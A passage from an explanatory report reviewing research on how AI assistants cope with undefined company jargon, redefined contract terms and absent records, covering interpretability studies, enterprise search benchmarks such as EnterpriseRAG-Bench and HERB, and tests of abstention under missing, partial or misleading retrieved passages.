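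Wu and Xiao also scored 6,529 contract questions and divided them into five bands by risk. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 300 from each band and got 1% wrong in the lowest and 52% in the highest. The top two bands held 23% of the questions and an estimated 66% of the errors, so a reviewer could find most of the trouble by checking about a quarter of the collection. (The 1,500 questions in the definition test are these same samples. They contain more hard questions than the full collection, which is why the error rate there was 21% and not 13%.)

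The method needs the correct answer, so it can't warn an employee when they ask a question. The small model's own uncertainty, which doesn't require the answer, was nearly useless on redefined words (AUROC 0.54). The method's score also mostly finds questions that are hard for any reason, not specifically those with missing definitions, since it ranked errors on words in their usual meaning even better than errors on redefined words.

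### How far the results reach

The main limitation of Wu and Xiao's study is that the models had to pick one of four options and could not abstain, ask or search. A model that would have asked "Does the agreement define Trademarks?" had to choose a letter anyway. The answers gave little warning that a definition was missing, but this is only indirect evidence about whether an assistant would notice the gap in conversation. The tests of repeated answers also used only DeepSeek V4 Flash, so GPT-6 Astra might do better.

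The questions vary in quality. Models drafted most of them, along with the answer keys. When one of the researchers checked 27 questions against their sources, the sources supported 10 of the keys. Another 14 questions were invalid or lacked enough support in the source, and 3 were borderline. These figures overstate the problem, since 17 of the 27 questions were chosen because two screening models had disagreed about them. Removing the 14 bad questions barely changed the rankings, but most of the other keys remain unchecked.

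The made-up-vocabulary set seems the most reliable. In a separate check of 20 questions from each set, both screening models supported the answer key for 18 of the made-up-vocabulary questions, 13 of the contract questions, 5 from the exchange and 3 from Reddit. Wu and Xiao treat the exchange and Reddit sets as exploratory.

It is also unclear how often the problem arises. Adding definitions changed scores by about one point or less on two public tests of contract reading. One of those tests has questions about a clause's content, and the answers often don't depend on exactly what a defined term covers.

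### How models recognize names

Research on models' internal workings may help explain why an unfamiliar code prompts more caution than a familiar word. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler signals. They found one signal that was active mainly for names the model could recall facts about, and another that was active mainly for names it couldn't. Both worked across basketball players, films, cities and songs.

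The researchers then changed the strength of these signals. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made the smaller model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and could also make the model decline a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" signal could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Part of the effect comes from attention, the process by which a model draws information from earlier words. When the "unknown" signal is strong, the parts of the model that retrieve facts attend less to the name.

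The "unknown" signal also responded to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", altered titles of a film and a Beatles song. Each word is common, so the signal must depend on the whole name. This could help a model recognize an unfamiliar codename that combines ordinary words in an unusual way, but it would not help with "qualified opportunity", which is a common phrase.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account of the Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin experiments, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to answer unless it recognized the name. When the researchers activated the "known" signals for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

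Another of their examples is closer to the case of a redefined word. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. It recognized his name, and the "known" signals were weakly active even though it couldn't correctly name one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed those signals strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

Lindsey and colleagues caution that they have found only part of the mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" signals was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be very strong to have any effect.

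### Recognition without abstention

Studies from 2026 suggest that models often register internally that a name is unknown but answer anyway. For example, the Polish models in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* refused twice and hedged once in 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of whom didn't exist.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, looked for the reason in Gemma 2 2B. Using the model's internal state, a simple classifier could perfectly separate questions about real things from questions about invented ones. But the internal direction that marked something as invented was about 83 degrees from the one that produced a refusal, where 0 degrees would make them the same signal and 90 would make them unrelated. The angle was similar in four models. Tilting the detection signal 15 degrees toward refusal raised refusals on the harder questions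 about invented things from 13% to 60%, while the model wrongly refused 1.8% of questions about real things.

One result from Galeone and colleagues seems to conflict with the 2024 study by Ferrando and colleagues. Ferrando's group produced refusals by strengthening an "unknown" signal, but Galeone's group strengthened a similar signal in the same model up to fifty times with no effect on refusals. The studies used different signals and different questions. A likely explanation is that many signals in the model are associated with unknown names, and only some of them influence the answer.

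In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured whether each model, before it wrote anything, was more likely to begin an answer or a reply such as "I don't know". On average, the models leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions (range 11% to 41%). The parts of the model that promoted an answer tended to act before those that promoted abstention, which were often too weak to reverse the leaning toward an answer.

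This is nearly the opposite of the finding for Claude 3.5 Haiku, where declining was the default. The models and methods differ, so both accounts may be right. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the relevant internal signals. It improved the choice between answering and abstaining by 12.2 points and reduced needless abstention from 32% to 13%. Developers could use the classifier to trigger a search, but a company that rents a model as a service usually can't see these signals.

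How often a model invents an answer can also depend on the type of question. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four small models 15 kinds of question about made-up subjects. The models invented answers more often when a simple general rule could approximate the link between a subject and its answer, as with a landmark and its country. The correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.84. When asked which country the nonexistent Tedoso Hall is in, one model answered "United States". An employee's question that calls for an obvious type of answer, such as which department handles KLR reviews, could have a similar effect, but Lu and colleagues didn't test workplace questions.

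In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, still claimed to recognize 14–20% of made-up names. A model may therefore also fail to notice that the definition of an opaque code is missing.

### From names to redefined words

None of these studies of internal signals examined redefined words, so it is an inference that "Trademarks" activates something like the "known" signal, which then suppresses any tendency to decline. The Karpathy example supports this inference because the model recognized the name but lacked the fact. Further support comes from Wu and Xiao's finding that stated confidence was somewhat informative for invented words but uninformative for redefined ones.

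Ferrando and colleagues warn, however, that the signals they found may be specific to recalling facts, and may not show that models can recognize other gaps in their knowledge. Answering a question about the reporting clause mainly requires interpreting a passage, which may involve different mechanisms. The model could also choose the usual meaning simply because it makes the sentence coherent, without any signal of familiarity. A direct test would compare the model's internal signals when it reads the clause with and without the Exhibit A definition, and give it the option to ask for the definition.

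## What tests on simulated company records show

A missing definition is hard to detect from a model's own answers, but searching the company's records might work better. If the assistant looks up KLR and finds no explanation, it has a reason to ask or abstain. This is reliable only if the search finds the answer whenever the company has it and the model notices when the passages don't answer the question.

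### Why researchers invent companies

Testing how an assistant handles private jargon requires a company's messages, tickets and files, plus questions with known answers. Companies seldom release such records because they are confidential. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) points out that the questions are also expensive to write. One public benchmark for document search required 12,000 hours of human annotation, and confidentiality rules can prevent a company from hiring outsiders for the work. Researchers therefore use language models to generate the records of fictional companies.

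Sun and colleagues named their simulated company Redwood Inference. They first wrote, with a model's help, a company overview, a list of major initiatives, a staff directory, a folder structure and instructions on what each folder should contain. Models then used this material to generate about 512,000 documents across nine kinds of source, including emails, support tickets, meeting transcripts and wiki pages. More than half are Slack threads.

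When the researchers asked the model for 100 documents based only on the company overview, over 40% had a near duplicate. They fixed this by dividing each source into narrow topics. They then made the collection messier by moving 8% of the documents to the wrong folders and adding near copies with changed facts.

Redwood's simulated documents are as similar to their closest neighbors as those in a sample of real files from the researchers' own company. Both score 0.83 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.69 for a collection of web pages. A search at Redwood therefore has to pick the right document out of many similar ones, as it would at a real company. The conversations are less realistic, because the simulated staff rarely wander off topic. The model also tended to call companies some variant of "ACME", so its codenames may be more predictable than real ones.

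### EnterpriseRAG-Bench: perfect on absent answers, poor on reworded questions

The benchmark has 500 questions. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers and also graded them, using documents from three search methods:

- Keyword search (a standard formula called BM25) ranks documents by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight.
- Vector search compares the embeddings of the question and the documents.
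- An agent explores the folders with command-line tools for up to ten minutes per question.

| Measure | Keyword search | Vector search | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all 500 questions | 68.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| Correct answers, 175 basic questions | 79.4% | 50.3% | 65.7% |
| Correct answers, 125 reworded questions | 44.8% | 32.8% | 42.4% |
| Right document found, 125 reworded questions | 43.2% | 24.8% | 29.6% |
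| Correct answers, 20 questions with no answer in the records | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The reworded questions avoid the documents' own vocabulary. At the freight company, one might be "What do I hand in before we renegotiate lane prices?" when the relevant page mentions only KLR. An employee who types "KLR" is more likely to find the page, since keyword search is good at finding rare strings of letters. Sun and colleagues don't report a separate score for questions that contain codenames or acronyms.

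The questions with no answer were hard to spot. An agent wrote each one by reading a group of related documents and asking for a detail just outside what they covered, so a search would return plausible pages. But 20 questions are too few to show that failures are rare, since a system that failed on 10% of such questions would still get all 20 right about one time in eight. The three perfect scores also come from the same questions and answering model, so they are not independent.

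Vector search did worst even on the reworded questions, which should have suited it because embeddings are supposed to capture meaning. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because embedding models learn from public text and have seen few project codenames and internal acronyms. They also mention unfamiliar formats, such as tickets, and the style of workplace chat, but they didn't test any of these explanations.

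Vocabulary probably explains only part of vector search's difficulty. In *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues ran the same 500 questions on 1,144 documents and then on ever larger parts of the collection, always including the relevant documents. They used a different embedding model and a score from 0 to 100 that combines correctness and completeness. With vector search, the score fell from 58 to 30 as the collection grew, although the vocabulary of the questions and the relevant documents stayed the same. Much of the difficulty must therefore come from competition among similar documents. To measure the effect of vocabulary, researchers could replace the codenames with ordinary words and see whether vector search catches up.

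All but one of the creators of the Sun and colleagues benchmark work for Onyx, which sells enterprise search. Onyx's own product ranks first on the benchmark page with a score of 72.4, next to an offer to run it on the visitor's data. That ranking deserves some caution. However, the three search methods in the table are standard, and the data and code are public. Keyword search also outperformed vector search in separate tests by Wang and colleagues.

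### An absent record and a missed one

These results fit an assistant that can detect when the passages it retrieved lack an answer, but can't tell whether the company has no record or the search missed it. In both cases, the assistant receives a few related documents and no answer.

The benchmark can't show how often an assistant confuses the two, because it doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions. If the records contain the answer, "I couldn't find this" and a confident made-up answer both count as incorrect. With keyword search, 55% of the answers to reworded questions were incorrect, and any share of those could be abstentions. An assistant that replied "That isn't in our records" to every question would score 100% on the 20 questions with no answer.

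*Beyond Top-K* (2026) reports a much smaller test, with 51 questions, five of which had no answer. Two of the systems tested never invented an answer to those five. One, a simple text search, never abstained on an answerable question, but the other abstained on eight. A system can therefore score perfectly on unanswerable questions either by distinguishing them from answerable ones or by abstaining too readily.

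When an assistant finds nothing, the chance that the company really has no record depends on how often its searches fail:

chance that no record exists = u / (u + (1 − u)m)

Here u is the share of questions that the records don't answer, and m is the share of the remaining questions for which the search misses the record with the answer. The formula assumes that the model always detects when the passages it receives lack the answer.

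Keyword search missed the right document for about 57% of the reworded questions and 22% of the basic ones. If one question in ten had no answer in the records, only 16% of failed searches at the higher miss rate would mean that no record exists, and 33% at the lower rate. Definitions of private terms are probably absent more often, since staff may never write them down. But even if half of all terms had no written definition, 36% of failed searches at the higher miss rate would have missed a definition that exists.

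This is another reason for the assistant to report only that its search found nothing. It should also say what it searched for, because the employee may know another name to try.

*Follow the Entities* (Jeong, Jauhar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked how the first version of a specification represented digital signing. The answer was in two documents, but the agent was working through a tree of topics, looked in the wrong branches, and concluded that no such document existed.

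Their own system, CorpusMap, creates a page for each person, project or product that appears in at least two documents. The page lists the names used for it and links to every document that mentions it. At the freight company, a page for key lane renewals could list "KLR" as another name and lead the assistant to documents that use either name. On 80 questions that each took several documents to answer, CorpusMap raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of correct answers from 67% to 81%. Even with CorpusMap, the model found only 71% of the documents it needed, in a collection of just 2,819.

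Missed records become more common as a collection grows. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, an agent that browsed folders scored 77 on the smallest collection and 31 on the full one. On a sample of 150 questions, they also measured how often each method found at least one relevant document in the full collection:

| Search method | Found a relevant document |
|---|---|
| Agent browsing folders | 39.0% |
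| Keyword search | 71.6% |
| Agent using keyword search | 78.0% |

An assistant that has only browsed folders therefore has little basis for saying that a record doesn't exist. Searching the whole collection by keyword first would make that claim more believable, though still far from certain.

Wang and colleagues also found that systems that searched once tended to decline to answer when they had no evidence, while the browsing agent sometimes gave an unsupported answer. Their prompts may have contributed to this difference. The prompt for the single-search systems included an instruction to say so if the passages were insufficient. The agent's prompt included an instruction to answer only from the documents, but none for what to do if they lacked the answer.

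### HERB: most unanswerable questions get an answer

On an older benchmark, models did much worse with questions whose answers weren't in the records. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents HERB, Salesforce's simulation of a software company with 530 employees and 30 products. Its 39,190 records include Slack messages, documents, meeting transcripts and proposed code changes.

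The researchers first wrote 41 question templates by hand, such as one for finding out who wrote and reviewed a product's requirements document. They then designed workflows that would produce the evidence needed to answer the questions, and language models wrote the messages and documents. Some products change their names partway through, so an assistant has to connect records under the old name with records under the new one.

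HERB has 815 answerable questions and 699 unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions use the same templates but concern products whose records lack the evidence needed to answer them. For example, one asks for the demo links that a team shared for competitors' products, although the team never discussed competitors.

The table shows selected results. The answerable score runs from 0 to 100 and averages results across four types of question. In the ReAct setup, the model alternates between reasoning and calling search tools.

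| Setup | Model | Score on answerable questions | Unanswerable questions recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | GPT-4o | 4.6 | 88.7% |
| Keyword and vector search | GPT-4o | 20.6 | 25.3% |
| GraphRAG, which searches a network of linked facts | GPT-4o | 10.3 | 63.4% |
| ReAct | GPT-4o | 33.0 | 23.0% |
| ReAct | o4-mini | 28.5 | 6.0% |
| ReAct | Llama 4 Maverick | 29.0 | 57.2% |
| ReAct | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.4 | 63.7% |
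| All records for the product, no search | GPT-4o | 38.8 | 59.9% |
| All records for the product, no search | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.6 | 60.8% |

Without any documents, GPT-4o recognized most of the unanswerable questions but could answer almost nothing. Search results improved its answers but made it far worse at recognizing when there was no answer. This fits Baidya's explanation for the poor results of a more elaborate search.

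The choice of model mattered as much as the choice of search. In the same ReAct setup, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized ten times as many unanswerable questions as o4-mini, though the two scored similarly on answerable ones. A company therefore can't infer from an assistant's good answers that it will also abstain when a question is unanswerable.

In the last two rows, the researchers gave the model every record for the product, which separates the effect of search from the model's judgment. Gemini's score on answerable questions tripled, which supports their conclusion that search is the main bottleneck. But it still failed to recognize 39% of the unanswerable questions, a problem that even a perfect search would not have solved.

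The setup may explain part of the ReAct result. Another model checked whether each response was satisfactory, and if it wasn't, the system fell back on ordinary keyword and vector search. An honest "I couldn't find this" could fail the check and trigger another attempt with a method that recognized only a quarter of unanswerable questions. Allowing up to 20 attempts instead of one raised GPT-4o's answerable score from 33.0 to 37.3 but lowered its recognition of unanswerable questions from 23.0% to 19.2%. An assistant that treats every abstention as a failed attempt will eventually answer even questions that have no answer.

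### Why the two benchmarks disagree

In both benchmarks, assistants often failed to find answers that the records contained. Results differed for questions whose answers were not in the records. GPT-5.4 scored 100% on these in one benchmark, while the models in the other recognized between 6% and 64% of them when they had to search.

HERB tested older models, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Its questions may also be harder to decline. For example, "Find the demo links" implies that the links exist, and a large collection will contain other links that look suitable. HERB has 35 times as many unanswerable questions, so its figures are less affected by chance.

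In Jeong and colleagues' newer HERB tests, GPT-5.6 Sol with CorpusMap scored 68 on the 238 questions about content, compared with 39 for the best search system in the original study. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the newer tests used a smaller collection and a different grader, and left out the unanswerable questions.

Sharma and colleagues provide more recent evidence from other collections. They had Claude models search two sets of documents and judge whether each question was answerable. On 120 unanswerable questions about IBM technical support, written by people, the models were right 54–83% of the time. On 38 such questions about fictional company policies, they were right only 21–47% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 34% on the policy questions in the standard setup, below the older Opus 5 at 47%. (Runs that crashed or ran out of time count as wrong, which mainly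 lowers the scores of the smallest model, Haiku 4.5.)

Better models alone therefore don't explain the perfect scores on EnterpriseRAG-Bench. The studies also differ in how the questions were written, the instructions and the search process, so it isn't possible to say how much each contributes. A company that wants to know how its assistant handles absent records should test it with questions about records the company doesn't have.

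The Claude models were even worse at recognizing when they should ask for a detail missing from a question, with accuracy ranging from 0% to 42%. When a reference could mean more than one thing, as KLR could if two departments used it differently, accuracy ranged from 0% to 69%. Each of these sets contained 13 questions or fewer, so the exact figures mean little. Still, an assistant that can recognize a missing record may not recognize when it needs to ask a question.

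### RCL: checking for missing definitions in private code

An assistant can recognize that it missed a record only if it has independent evidence that the record exists. A company's code provides this evidence more readily than ordinary documents do, because programmers name and define functions that other parts of the code call by name. A model that hasn't seen a function's definition may invent a plausible one, much as it might invent an expansion for KLR.

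Ravuri (2026), in *RCL*, proposes a check that runs after the search and before the model writes any code. RCL stands for "retrieval-confidence layer". It uses a call graph, a map of which functions use which others, to estimate what the model will need. It then calculates how much of this the search found:

coverage = needed names found / all needed names

Next, it gives each missing name a novelty score from 0 to 1. The score is higher if similar names are rare in public code, if the name looks like an in-house invention, and if a model rates it as unfamiliar. The average over the missing names goes into a second formula:

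confidence = coverage × (1 − novelty)

Suppose a task needs five functions and the search finds four. If the missing one is a common date formatter with a novelty of 0.1, confidence is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the model can probably complete the task without seeing it. If the missing function is specific to the freight company and has a novelty of 0.9, confidence falls to 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

One unfamiliar name keeps the confidence score low, however much else the search finds. If the search finds 99 of 100 functions and the missing one has a novelty of 0.9, confidence is only about 0.10. RCL's approach therefore suits private terms better than Baidya's incompleteness measure, which a single undefined acronym hardly affects.

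If confidence is below a set threshold, RCL searches again for the missing names. If confidence is still low after a fixed number of searches, the model writes the code anyway and the system marks the code for human review. This resembles a stated guess, except that the mark shows only that confidence was low, not what the model assumed.

The evidence so far comes from a very small pilot, in which Ravuri created a codebase with 16 functions and gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 nine tasks. The table compares RCL with an ordinary search and with a search that always retrieves more code.

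| Method | Needed names retrieved | Needed functions used | Calls to nonexistent functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 78.2% | 79.8% | 10 |
| Larger search | 94.0% | 82.5% | 10 |
| RCL | 92.5% | 84.1% | 7 |

RCL triggered a second search on only three of the nine tasks, and on those, calls to nonexistent functions fell from seven to three. On the other six, the model received the same code with RCL as with ordinary search, yet made four such calls with RCL and three without. That difference can only be chance, and with so few tasks, chance could also explain some of the improvement on the first three. Ravuri hasn't yet compiled or run the generated code, and describes the result as suggestive.

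The idea may be more useful than the result. Ordinary documents have no call graph, but a company could index every acronym and codename in its files. If the index lists KLR in 40 documents and the search has returned only five, the assistant has good reason to keep looking. If KLR isn't in the index at all, the employee may have misspelled it or heard it only in conversation. But the index can't show whether any of the 40 documents defines the term. Like a dictionary, it would also have trouble with restricted files and redefined words.

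## How assistants use missing, partial and misleading passages

When a search for KLR finds messages but no definition, the assistant's reply depends on how its model uses those messages. Researchers can study this separately from search quality by controlling the passages the model receives. For example, they can leave out the passage with the answer or change a name in it.

### What makes passages sufficient

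A passage can be about the right subject and still not answer the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory housed room 404, which supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage explaining that a 404 error means a missing web page is highly relevant, but it doesn't name the laboratory.

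*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this distinction by defining passages as sufficient context for a question if a plausible answer exists given the information in them. The answer doesn't have to be correct, so software can check for sufficient context without knowing the right answer.

This creates two problems for private terms. First, an old glossary page that expands KLR incorrectly is still sufficient context for "What does KLR stand for?" Second, the clause about reporting misuse of the "Trademarks" supports a plausible answer by itself, so a checker that hasn't seen Exhibit A could reasonably rate it sufficient.

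The definition also covers ambiguity. Suppose Mia from New York plays basketball in one passage and Mia from California plays volleyball in another. Together, the passages are sufficient for "What sport does Mia play?", because the assistant can answer for either Mia. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for naming Ali's country, since it could mean Paris, Texas. Two glossary entries for KLR would be sufficient if one were labeled "pricing" and the other "legal". Without labels, the assistant couldn't tell which meaning belongs to which team.

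To test whether software could apply the definition, the researchers labeled 115 questions and their passages by hand. They made the set difficult by including information that was closely related to a question but not enough to answer it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of the labels. The researchers then used it to sort questions from three public benchmarks.

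### Answering without enough information

Models abstained less often when they were given passages to read. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% of questions to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is good, because a model that has the answer should give it. But wrong answers also became more common when the passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller Google model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones.

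Models also correctly answered 35–62% of the questions that lacked sufficient context. Joren and colleagues think most of these answers came from knowledge learned in training. In other cases, the model guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question, or the passage supplied one fact and the model filled in the rest. A rule to abstain whenever the context is insufficient would lose many correct answers to public questions. It should lose far fewer on private terms, since the model did not learn their meanings in training.

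The paper proposes a more selective method, in which one model judges whether the context is sufficient and the answering model estimates its own chance of being right. A simple statistical formula combines the two into a risk of error, and the system abstains if the risk is too high. The company can move the cutoff to get more answers or fewer mistakes. Among the questions the system answered, this method raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% compared with using the model's own estimate alone. In one combination of model and benchmark, the sufficiency check did not improve the results.

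The gain might be smaller for redefined words, which neither signal is likely to catch.

More recent evidence suggests that retrieval can make models more willing to admit ignorance. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on 300 questions about Minecraft features that were newer than the searchable documents. It also checked for signs that the models had learned about these features in training. On average, models correctly admitted that they lacked the answer on 17.1% of the questions without retrieval and 56.4% after one search.

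The studies probably disagree partly because their models abstained at different rates without passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro declined most questions when they had no passages, so their abstention rates could fall much further than they could rise. The models in the Minecraft test seldom admitted ignorance without passages. For a question about copper horse armor, the search returned pages that listed leather, iron, gold and diamond armor, which gave the models a reason to notice that copper was missing. The studies also measured abstention differently. Joren and colleagues counted every abstention, including those on questions that a model should have answered.

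Thakur and colleagues don't give credit to answers that deny something exists. Even with the search results, Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would provide 0 armor points, when the correct figure is 4. An assistant that said KLR reviews don't exist would be making the same mistake.

### A plausible passage with the wrong answer

A missing answer at least leaves a gap for the model to notice, whereas a wrong answer fills it. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared these cases by asking the same questions with four different sets of passages:

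- **Supportive:** all five passages come from sources that answer the question.
- **Degraded:** three passages support the answer, and two are related but don't contain it.
- **Missing:** all five passages are related, but none contains the answer.
- **Misleading:** software replaces the right answer in one passage with a wrong one of the same type, and the other four passages don't contain the answer.

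One example changed the name in a passage about the singer Tami Lynn to "Anne Archer" and left every other detail the same. The model should answer in the supportive and degraded conditions and abstain in the others.

Setiawan tested three small open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions. Software could make a clean replacement for 532 of them. The table compares five policies for deciding when to abstain, with results averaged across the models and two question sets. The last column covers only questions that the model had shown it could answer.

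| Policy | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with supportive passages | Needless abstention with degraded passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the passages | 58.2% | 91.7% | 2.2% |
| Also abstain if they are insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% | 8.7% |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 11.5% |
| Compare with an answer from memory | 13.3% | 33.4% | 55.7% |
| Check the passages against an answer from memory | 14.0% | 54.7% | 51.4% |

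With the instruction to abstain, the models answered 1% or less of the questions in the missing condition, but 41.6% in the misleading condition. Of the answers in the misleading condition, 63% repeated the planted falsehood and only 3% were correct.

Setiawan attributes the failure to the prompt, which has the model check whether the passages contain enough information to answer. The model correctly concludes that they do. Reasoning for longer about the same question barely helps, because it doesn't require the model to check whether the information is true.

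The last two policies check whether the passages conflict with what the model learned in training. The model answers once with the passages and once without them. One policy compares the two answers and abstains if they differ. The other uses a separate model to check whether any passage contradicts the answer from memory. Both caught most of the misleading passages but also rejected many correct answers. When the model had no confident answer from memory, both accepted the answer from the passages.

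The results may not carry over to larger models, which Setiawan didn't test. The study also used only one altered passage at a time, with nothing to contradict it.

### Old definitions and other teams' definitions

Setiawan's passages were about public facts, but a similar failure seems likely with company glossaries. An instruction to abstain when information is missing won't stop an assistant from using an outdated entry for KLR, or from applying the pricing team's definition to a legal department memo, because either definition appears to answer the question.

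Checking passages against the model's trained-in knowledge would be no better. The model has no confident meaning for KLR, so the check would accept whatever the glossary contains. With "Trademarks", the check could do harm. The model strongly associates the word with its usual meaning, which conflicts with the contract's definition, so the system might decline to answer even though the search had found the right text.

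An assistant can judge these passages only by comparing them with other company records. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses a prompt that sorts search results by how they relate to each other. Two of its categories fit private terms well:

- **Outdated information:** the results disagree because the facts changed. For two dated entries from the same team, the assistant should normally use the later one.
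- **Complementary information:** the question is underspecified and several answers are correct. For entries from two teams, the assistant should give both meanings or ask which team the employee means.

This works only if the search returns both entries, because with just one the assistant has no conflict to classify. It can still show where the meaning came from: "The pricing team's glossary, last updated in March 2024, defines KLR as key lane renewal." An employee who knows that the meaning has since changed may notice the date.

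Old messages could make matters worse by repeating the old meaning. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) altered up to three of the passages given to Llama 3.1 8B. Of the questions the model had answered correctly with the original passages, it failed to answer 36% correctly after one alteration, 54% after two and 72% after three. In many of these failures, the model abstained. But 58% of the answers that repeated a planted detail also declined to commit. So an assistant might say it lacks enough information and still pass on the wrong meaning, which the employee may remember.

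### Passages that cover part of a question

People often ask several things at once, and company records may answer only some of them. Mohammadi (*When the Knowledge Runs Out*, 2026) scored each part of these questions separately. One question covers whether a student's overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score they need, and whether their average grade is high enough. The supplied material might cover any one part, some pairs of parts, or all three.

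The pilot used 30 cases and collected five answers to each. Some of the material could lead a reader to a wrong conclusion. In one case, it said that visa applicants pay a health surcharge and that their families have the same healthcare entitlement as they do, but it didn't say what the surcharge covers. A reader could easily conclude that paying it makes healthcare free.

Mohammadi tested each model with a basic prompt and with the same prompt plus a sentence telling it to answer only from the material and to say so if the material didn't cover part of the question.

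| Outcome | Claude Haiku 4.5, basic | Claude Haiku 4.5, added sentence | Llama 3.1 8B, basic | Llama 3.1 8B, added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim on a part that the material didn't cover | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Unsupported claim added to a correct answer | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| No answer to a part that the material covered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

The added sentence almost eliminated invented answers to the parts that the passages didn't cover. It might also help an assistant that has found only some of the facts about KLR reviews.

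The remaining mistakes were harder to see, as the models tended to state the material more strongly than it justified. For example, "many job sites prohibit bots" became "No", and "most programmes require 6.5" became a requirement for a particular student. These mistakes were also hard to count. When a stronger model graded the same answers, the measured rate of added claims after the extra instruction rose from 2% to 17% for Claude and from 8% to 19% for Llama.

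Mohammadi's scoring rules don't quite match what an employee needs. They treat it as correct to say nothing about a part of the question that the passages don't cover, and they count a hedged guess as an unsupported claim, so an assistant that ignored the question about forms would score better than one that offered a guess and labeled it as a guess. But silence can mislead an employee, as it could have with the "Create FZ for PO" email.

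### Passages that give only a broader answer

Sometimes a passage answers the question too generally. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) studied questions such as which disease the drug lovastatin treats. The expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia, but the passage might mention only the broader family, hyperlipidemia. The paper calls guessing a specific answer from this kind of passage "Category-Level Answering from Deficient Evidence" (CLADE).

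The main test had 856 multiple-choice questions about drugs and diseases, each with an option for "not enough information". The results combine three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and are adjusted for how the models answered with no passage. A passage that named only the family lowered abstention by 13.8 percentage points compared with one that named neither the family nor the disease. Slightly more than half of the extra answers were wrong.

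Rayeed and colleagues then edited passages that originally named the exact disease. Replacing that name with the name of the disease's family left abstention 17.4 points lower than deleting the whole sentence, which is good evidence that the broad name itself encourages models to guess. Telling models to abstain when a passage named only a broad category raised abstention by 15.2 points on such passages. It also raised abstention by 9.1 points on passages that named the exact disease, so the instruction made the models more cautious in general without teaching them to distinguish the two cases.

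The multiple-choice format may exaggerate the problem, because it had no option for "some form of hyperlipidemia". In a smaller test with free-text answers, the models named the disease family 17.5–45% of the time when the passage mentioned only the family. That answer is incomplete but true, and more useful than naming the wrong disease or saying "I don't know".

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, present a method that produces such answers deliberately. It has four steps:

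1. The model writes a normal answer.
2. It splits the answer into separate claims and estimates its confidence in each.
3. For each doubtful claim, it writes a series of less specific versions and estimates its confidence in those. An exact date of birth might become a month and year, then only a year.
4. It rebuilds the answer, using the most specific version of each claim that is above a chosen confidence level. If none qualifies, it drops the claim.

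In tests with five models on two sets of factual writing tasks, this balanced accuracy and detail better than removing doubtful claims did.

The method relies on the model's confidence, which is a poor guide when an organization has redefined a word. For a private term, the assistant could instead make the most specific statement that the passages support. If the only evidence is a message that calls KLR "one of pricing's yearly reviews", the assistant can repeat that description. If the company also has a list of pricing's yearly reviews, the assistant could show the employee the list and ask which one they mean.

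### Answering the public part and leaving the private term open

Suppose an employee of the freight company asks, "What is a bill of lading, when is the next KLR review, and which documents do I bring?" The search returns a calendar entry for a KLR review on Thursday at 2 p.m. and a message in which someone from pricing wrote, "For KLR, most people bring last year's rate sheet," but neither explains what KLR means.

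| Part of the question | Evidence | Supported answer | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is a bill of lading? | Trained-in knowledge of a standard shipping term | "It is the document a carrier issues to confirm which goods it has received for shipment." | Declining because the company's records don't define it |
| When is the next KLR review? | The calendar entry | "The calendar shows one on Thursday at 2 p.m." | Declining because KLR is unexplained |
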